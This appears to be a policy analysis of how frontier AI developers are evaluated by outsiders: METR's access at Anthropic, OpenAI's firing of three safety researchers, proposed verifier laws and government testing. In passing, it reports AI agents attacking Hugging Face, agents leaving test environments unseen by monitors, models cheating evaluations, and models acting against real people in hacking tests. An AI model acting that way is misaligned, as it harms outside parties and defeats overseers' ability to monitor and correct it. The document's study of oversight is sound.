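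### From a veto to employee-like access

In his 12 September 2026 essay calling for the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise settled who would control publication. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

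METR wrote at least one publication, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. The disclosure is reassuring about this review, but the public would probably never have heard of one that Anthropic vetoed.

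On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

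Most evaluators will get less. NDTV describes three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle level | METR |

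SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some secrecy may be most justified on this subject, but approval over the entire report goes further than removing dangerous details. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. Anthropic chose METR, wrote the categories of permitted redactions and would presumably be free to end the arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedding evaluators in this way will make it seem normal for developers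 to set the terms.

The November assessment does not show how well the new terms work. McCandlish said it had begun well before the embedding programme and was separate from it, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. If the new, narrower categories protect the details of computing and training that Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive, METR's next report on the speed of research could have much the same gaps.

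### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, credits The Wall Street Journal with the first report. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Journal's anonymous sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the researchers at the time. They identified themselves on 8 October in a published letter to its board members and safety committees.

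Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

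Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account. He said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied leaking any. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

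OpenAI denies punishing the three for their views on safety. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each of them had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders referred to a serious breach of trust that the letter had not mentioned. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and they praised the three researchers' work and willingness to challenge ideas.

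Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, and it has legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, or may have left out parts that reflect badly on them. METR might know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR, as expected given its confidentiality rules.

The dismissals could weaken outside evaluation even if OpenAI was justified. METR's two investigations relied on employees who explained how the data had been produced and where to look. Employees who don't know what is allowed will probably tell evaluators less, and the evaluators may never learn what to ask. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also let the company show which one an employee had broken.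 METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would protect employees from managers who disliked their answers.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back out of its promise to embed evaluators. OpenAI replied that it remained committed, was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks. By mid-October, Anthropic had METR's staff working in its offices, was working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. OpenAI had still not completed its contracts. Under the White House accord, both companies now have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, but they don't have to give the auditor as much access as an embedded evaluator would have.

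### Shares, jobs and shared funders

An evaluator can have personal ties to a developer even if their employer takes no money from it. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule is clear and easy to check, but operational independence is harder to achieve for evaluators who use the company's computers, offices and free tokens.

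Owning shares in a developer can bias an evaluator's judgment in either direction. Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after METR published its assessment. Faster research alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may be good news for investors. A shareholder might therefore have been tempted to exaggerate the speed-up while playing down the risk. Brundage and colleagues accept a compromise that bars only the lead auditor from holding a direct stake, which would leave the rest of the team open to that temptation.

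Business relationships create similar problems for commercial evaluators. Faculty, the AI company that will evaluate Anthropic's models, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to help other companies adopt Claude. The partnership probably accounts for a small share of Accenture's revenue, but the people running it would not welcome a damning evaluation of the product they sell.

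People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before starting METR. Korbak and Balesni moved from evaluators to developers. In 2025, when Korbak worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research, they led an influential paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, with Barnes as a co-author. About a year later, Korbak was OpenAI's contact for a METR investigation.

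Such connections help evaluators because former colleagues know which questions to ask and are more likely to trust each other with an honest answer. They also make it socially harder to accuse a friend's team of negligence, and they can look suspicious when a company and its employees disagree about whether a conversation was collaboration or a leak.

METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not mention the developers' investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested. Tallinn is the main funder of grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. METR lists both organisations among its supporters. It has many donors, so it probably doesn't need to please any one of them. An investor might also fund evaluations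 because he fears what the company could build. But METR should say how much each donor gives, so that readers can judge how much it depends on people with a stake in the result.

Some of METR's other money comes through Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which have roots in effective altruism, the movement that Trump officials distrusted. This could create the opposite bias, towards finding danger, because many people in that movement entered the field because they feared an AI catastrophe. METR's two major reports are some evidence against such a simple bias. In them, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and described OpenAI as forthcoming.

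Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR tries to reduce conflicts and discloses in its reports any that remain. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out another evaluator's approach. These policies are useful, but each evaluator writes and enforces its own, just as developers do with their safety frameworks.

### Whether anyone else has the skill

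Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that hardly anyone else could do the work. Barnes argues that developers' safety arguments are becoming more complex and depend increasingly on how they trained their models. METR therefore has to follow the latest research closely and compete directly with frontier developers for staff. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at OpenAI or Anthropic would leave few people able to understand the evidence.

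METR's own work supports this. In six days its team reconstructed how hundreds of agents had cooperated, and it noticed that the transcripts were incomplete. A general auditing firm might have accepted the first 285 transcripts and based its report on them.

But skilled evaluators are scarce partly because few people have had access. People learn to evaluate frontier models by working with them and with records of how they behave, and developers decide who may do so. Anthropic's lower levels of access could help other organisations learn, but only if evaluators can still move to higher levels after publishing unwelcome findings.

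The shortage is also no reason for developers to set the terms. Making sense of tens of thousands of messages between AI agents takes rare skill, but deciding that an investigation should cover the company's safeguards as well as its agents takes much less. An outside panel could choose METR for its expertise, set the scope and settle disputes over redactions, while METR's researchers did the same technical work. The researchers would then have less reason to worry, while drafting, about whether the company would invite them back.

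## Licensed private verifiers and audits required by law

METR gets access only when a developer invites it, but a law could require developers to give evaluators access. American legislators have mostly proposed that private firms do this work. Under this approach, the government would set the safety results it wants and license competing firms to check whether developers achieve them. Recent bills call such a firm an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

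### A market in regulation

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensing private regulators to oversee AI companies. They thought that legislatures were too slow and knew too little to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that wrote their own rules would lack legitimacy. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would set the outcomes that regulators had to achieve, supervise them and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

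Suppose a government wants self-driving cars to cause no more than one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. It would only need to count injuries, leaving private regulators to decide how to prevent them. One regulator might inspect the cars' sensors, while another might collect recordings of near misses. Car makers would prefer whichever regulator got them under the limit most cheaply, so both would have a reason to improve their methods.

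Governments can't rank frontier AI verifiers by a similar count of the disasters, such as pandemics, that their clients have caused. The bills that borrow the idea use a judgement about risk instead of a measured outcome, which makes it much harder for a government to tell a good verifier from a lenient one.

### How California's bill lost its liability shield

The first major attempt was SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Under the original bill, private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify AI models and applications, and certification would give immunity from civil claims over harm, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit that sponsored the bill, wanted other states to adopt similar voluntary schemes, Axios' *Bill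 spotlight* (2025) reported.

The legal shield gave developers a reason to volunteer, but it also made lenient certifiers more attractive. A lax certifier would have sold the same protection as a strict one while asking for fewer changes to the product. The protection would also have mattered most when the certifier had been wrong and someone had been harmed.

By January 2026 the bill had become a plan for a state standards commission and IVOs, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Business groups still objected. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, infrastructure and many other fields, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a trade association, feared a patchwork of conflicting state rules.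 Opponents of a companion bill had also argued that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". That was a fair description, but the objection was circular because few firms will train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Several earlier California bills had required audits at some stage, but as of July 2026 none had become law with that requirement.

The governor signed a much reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission and does not require any developer to hire an IVO. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Working groups that advise the agency must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A developer that wants an assessment may choose its own IVO and pay it "reasonable market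 rates", provided the fee does not depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on any change in funding that affects its independence.

Little of the liability shield remains. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the other side can show how little the auditor examined. A May 2026 Connecticut law offers a similar benefit and sets up a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues report that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

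### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broader AI bill. It would have had CAISI, the federal testing office, license IVOs, and its audit rules drew some industry pushback, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July they turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The bill has three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

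The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two separate checks, and the largest developers would face both.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
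| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who may do it | A competent third party, if neither it nor the developer has a financial interest in the other | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer and the government simultaneously |

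The IVO assessment could identify a weak framework even if a company followed it faithfully, unlike the audits in Google's plan and the White House accord. It also covers models that a developer uses only internally, such as those OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would submit its proposed methods, its staff's qualifications and a plan for keeping up with the technology, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the department. Each developer would then choose its own IVO. The bill does not specify who pays the IVO, but presumably the developer would, since it has to "retain" the IVO.

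IVOs would get much better access than METR had at OpenAI. On request, a developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, limited only by security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO would describe any serious limits on its access in its report. A verifier who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", researchers at Virginia State University wrote in a study that Kalkar and colleagues quote.

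If an IVO finds that a developer's monitoring often misses agents that leave their test environment, it sends its report to the company and the department at the same time, so the company cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to describe its fix, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the fix is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the IVO's judgement to the department and publishes a redacted version of the report. If a federal or participating state official thinks the company has removed too much, the Under Secretary can read the full text and rule on the redactions. No official had this role when Anthropic redacted METR's findings, although the Under Secretary would be a political appointee.

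An IVO could not stop a release itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. For lesser dangers, the developer could release the model while the dispute continued. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding access or failing to file reports, but none specifically for rejecting an IVO's recommendations, though Commerce Department regulations could make some corrections mandatory.

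### A standard that weighs benefits against catastrophe

IVOs would verify that risk mitigation is "acceptable", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of both. This standard makes sense in principle, because a model that cured a common cancer might justify some danger that a slightly better chatbot would not.

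This test gives the verifier wide discretion. One IVO might count billions of dollars in economic growth as a benefit, while another might count only benefits that existing models cannot provide. The developer would also supply much of the evidence about what its model can do for customers. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a dishonest one could defend nearly any conclusion. The department could narrow this discretion by requiring minimum safeguards against particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, regardless of the model's benefits.

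Developers that passed would get no legal protection, unlike under California's original plan, but the IVO would. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would risk bankruptcy to certify a technology that might cause a billion dollars of damage. But the immunity would also cover gross carelessness, so the threat of losing its licence would have to keep an IVO careful.

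### Audits required in Illinois and external evaluation in Europe

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers only to describe how they use third parties.

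The Illinois law defines auditor independence narrowly. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The law does not define "financial interest". It also does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer or how many years an auditor may work for the same developer, and it sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can join a company they audited. It does require the audit report to name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

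Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer has complied with the law, which chiefly requires it to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law does not require them to judge whether the framework is strict enough. They will see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, but the developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The copy it must send the state is also redacted, so officials may be unable to judge whether the redactions were justified.

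The FRONTIER Act repeats much of the Illinois wording for its own compliance audit. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, which would probably displace the Illinois audit. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department licensed its first IVO as soon as the rules were due, developers would have until about July 2028 to hire one. Illinois will therefore probably require audits before federal IVO assessments begin, unless the federal law overrides it first.

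The European Union takes a looser approach in its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. If they found none, they must take the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception is practical when there are so few evaluators, but a developer could use it to avoid outside evaluation by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Having an outside body judge whether the terms were reasonable would close this gap.

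### Anthropic's draft bill, with no licences

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce secretary could issue an order first and defend it in court later.

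The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Kalkar and colleagues criticise the draft for limiting government action to dangers that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Far more common harms, such as an AI tool wrongly rejecting job applicants, would fall outside that limit. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, which use almost the same thresholds. The licences distinguish the draft from these laws more than its thresholds do.

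Anthropic had sounded more open to licensing in June. Its policy framework from that month, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, suggested exploring a licensing system and arranging pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. The framework also said that evaluators should be largely free to publish criticism, including of the developer's conduct during a review. OpenAI proposed in the same month that CAISI certify assessors.

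There is a reasonable case for starting without licences, because a slow or politically hostile department could leave developers with nobody to hire, or refuse to license the groups that know the most about frontier models. The FRONTIER Act does not fully solve this problem, because the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. But without licences, the government cannot remove a bad evaluator from the market. A temporary licence with a few basic conditions would let existing evaluators start work and let the government remove bad ones by withdrawing their licences.

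### What an auditor's signature should mean

Licensing an auditor does not determine how thorough an audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organisation, rather than mostly particular systems.

The first level, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. To check a claim about monitoring, for example, an AAL-1 auditor might test one system and read the company's description of its monitoring. An AAL-2 auditor might also inspect internal logs, question staff and find out who can switch the monitoring off. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so a law requiring them now would produce either no audits or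 false certificates.

Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act uses such a scale. Readers of two reports would have to compare the methods sections to learn which audit was more thorough, and redactions could make that impossible. Stating a level would help insurers and customers in particular, since they are unlikely to read the technical details.

An audit can also become outdated within days if the developer changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by requiring an IVO to send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds. That duty could be more useful than the six-monthly schedule, because leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a count that Kalkar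 and colleagues cite.

The rules on personal conflicts are also unsettled. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues endorse its rule that evaluators must step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in a company they evaluate. This is stricter than the compromise that Brundage and colleagues accept, which bars only the lead auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to companies they evaluate, as American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain services to their audit clients.

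People who evaluate AI for a living wrote much of this guidance. People from METR, the auditing institute AVERI and the research group Transluce helped write both AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators know which terms developers try to impose on them, but they also stand to gain from laws that require evaluations and could find it easy to meet standards they wrote. A licensing department should treat their work as expert advice and ask people outside the field to review it.

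### Too few clients to be independent

An auditor that owns no shares in AI developers and sells no consulting still depends on its clients for income. Some other professions limit the share of income that can come from one client to 10% or 15%. There are perhaps half a dozen leading developers, so a firm that divided its work equally among them would earn about a sixth of its income from each, which is above both limits.

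The firm could look for other work. Suppose it charges three developers $5 million a year each. To meet the 15% limit, it needs a total income of at least $33 million, including $18 million from elsewhere. Under the 10% limit, it needs $35 million from elsewhere. A large accounting or consulting firm could manage this easily, but such a firm often wants to sell the developers other services or resell their products. Forbidding these deals would protect the audit, though some firms would then choose the consulting work over auditing.

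Kalkar and colleagues propose widening the market, which would give IVOs more clients. They argue that present plans concentrate too much on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, while schools, employers and hospitals need to know how AI works in their own settings. The same model might need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. An IVO with hundreds of such customers could risk offending one developer. It might still need that developer's cooperation, because many of the products it evaluated would run on the developer's models. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore legally require developers to share the necessary information. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, which would benefit from a larger market.

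They also propose that developers pay into a compulsory fund instead of paying IVOs directly. They looked at how other fields keep payers and reviewers apart:

- The board that oversees auditors of American public companies collects compulsory fees from those companies, and the SEC approves its budget.
- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense.
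- Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about its content decisions, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million. The board still needs Meta to top up the trust.
- Clothing brands that sign the International Accord on factory safety pay fees on a sliding scale, but they join voluntarily.
- The US government and the motor industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees oversee the research and review the results.

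The first of these is the best model for frontier AI, because the companies cannot refuse to pay. Under the proposal, a fund administrator would invite licensed IVOs to bid for each evaluation. Each bidder would submit a plan stating the question, the methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would reject unqualified bidders before comparing prices and rotate the work when several qualified. The developer could object to an IVO that had a conflict of interest or lacked a relevant skill, but could not choose the replacement. The fund would pay the IVO for completing stages of the agreed plan, with no bonus for a pass or for finding more faults.

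An IVO could also conclude that it had too little evidence to decide. This option is useful because an IVO that can only pass or fail a model will hesitate to fail it without proof, so a developer may gain from withholding records. If the IVO can officially report that the developer did not provide enough evidence, withholding records no longer helps the developer pass. An arbitrator would rule on disputed requests for access, so an IVO could not demand secrets unrelated to its question.

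The plan's main weakness is that it depends on many new institutions. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the body to designate IVOs, the fund administrator, and the institutions to certify evaluators and validate their methods mostly do not exist yet. Waiting for all of them would leave developers in charge of evaluation for years. A government could start with the fund and the power to assign evaluators, which address the financial conflict directly, and add professional certificates later.

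### Whether verifiers would compete on leniency

The main objection to a market in verification is that developers will hire the most lenient verifiers. Credit-rating agencies inflated their ratings under similar pressure, and in Gujarat the same audit firm was more likely to pass a factory that had hired it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, counts the competitive incentives of private specialists among the bill's strengths. But competition rewards verifiers for satisfying the developers that pay them, and those developers may want a quick pass.

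The FRONTIER Act's best defence against conflicts of interest is that the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to meet the bill's safety standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. A verifier that hid a problem to please one client would therefore risk its entire business.

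The rule works only if someone discovers the failure. The bill lets the department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. But it does not set a minimum number of these re-checks, and an understaffed department might order very few. Requiring a different IVO to repeat a fixed share of assessments, chosen at random, would be safer.

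The rule could also encourage an IVO to protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a fix for each, which would make it hard for readers to find the one that mattered. The department would have to punish padded reports as well as lenient ones. It might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms held one, because the firm's clients would have few alternatives. Kalkar and colleagues propose using the fund to give grants to new evaluators, which would make the threat of revocation more believable.

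The bill does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO after one report. American public companies that change their financial auditor must disclose the change and any recent disagreements with the auditor, and the department could impose a similar duty on developers. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that would make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor. A fixed, non-renewable term for each IVO would be a stronger safeguard.

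Taking the choice of IVO away from developers would be a more complete solution. If a fund assigned the work partly on the basis of past quality, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, IVOs could still compete, but for the fund's approval. They would also have less reason to fear losing one of their few large clients. Congress could make this change to the FRONTIER Act without altering the bill's rules on licences, access or reporting.

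## Testing by government agencies and the proposal for an FAA-style regulator

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would examine developers and a government department would act on their findings. Governments can also test models with their own staff, as the United States and Britain already do with the developers' consent. Several proposals would make this testing compulsory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether a new type of aircraft is safe enough to carry passengers.

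### What government testers do now

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In August, Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'* said that CAISI had roughly 30 staff and the UK's AI Security Institute had three times as many. The British institute also has about eight times the budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. On those figures, CAISI can spend about $330,000 a year per employee and the British institute nearly $900,000. Large tests need computing power as well as people, so the gap in money may matter more than the gap in staff.

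CAISI works through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026. These cover testing before and after release, and developers may provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert. This option is useful because a released model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though it is capable of doing so. By testing without the refusals, evaluators can learn what someone could get from the model by stealing or jailbreaking it.

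Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require a developer to provide a model. A developer can provide one late, withhold it or let the agreement lapse. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's duties are not written into law. UK AISI has no statutory powers over developers either, and it acknowledged that some of its work with CAISI had depended on Anthropic and OpenAI providing in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. If either office finds a dangerous flaw, it can tell the developer but cannot require a fix.

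The two differ most in what they publish. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. In July 2026 it also published work on models that cheat in evaluations and on its attempts to defeat the monitors that companies use on their own agents. Government testers evidently make the same kinds of mistake as private ones. In August UK AISI disclosed that it had changed its procedures after models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

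CAISI has become quieter. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports, although it could keep testing models internally. On 8 July CAISI nevertheless published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the new Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level overall with an OpenAI model from the previous December. Later that month it assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, jointly with the British institute. By mid-November NIST, CAISI's parent institute, also listed a new CAISI guide to handling incidents during training and testing. These publications are useful, but they do not include the government's findings on the American models that Americans use every day.

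### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that instead gave the security agencies the lead on pre-release review. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

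A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or hospitals, to get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The government's access comes before the partners', so the general public may have to wait longer. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licence or clearance requirement.

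The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for these reviews was final. It did not release the document, the tests or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Gold reported that even people at the AI companies were unsure which models the government wanted to review.

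In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments have good reason to review powerful hacking tools before release, but she objects to a process that no developer, customer or member of Congress can predict or contest. She points to export controls on encryption. For decades the government published the key lengths at which the rules applied, so companies could tell whether their products were covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified. An AI framework could similarly name the abilities that trigger a review without publishing the test questions.

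De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to another authority. Each year, the government would publish how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Roughly 100 organisations already had early access to restricted models when she wrote, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Early access is commercially valuable, so officials could use it to reward friends.

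*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already handle secret information, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from developers.

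Classification is easy to defend for the test questions but much harder to defend for the length and outcome of a review.

The order has gaps that publication would not fill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers may decline to take part, "covered model" is undefined, and the funding is unclear. The threshold is also based only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with a pathogen might never qualify for review.

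### Amodei's agency, OpenAI's blueprint and ARI's conditions

Amodei's proposed agency would be able, from its first day, to block a model's release, according to Axios. His company, Anthropic, has since asked for less. Its October draft bill would require the government to get a court's agreement before blocking a model. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body. Sam Altman has proposed an international forum under American leadership, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

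OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would make testing compulsory but leave the decision to release a model with its developer. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, special hiring powers and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but it could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

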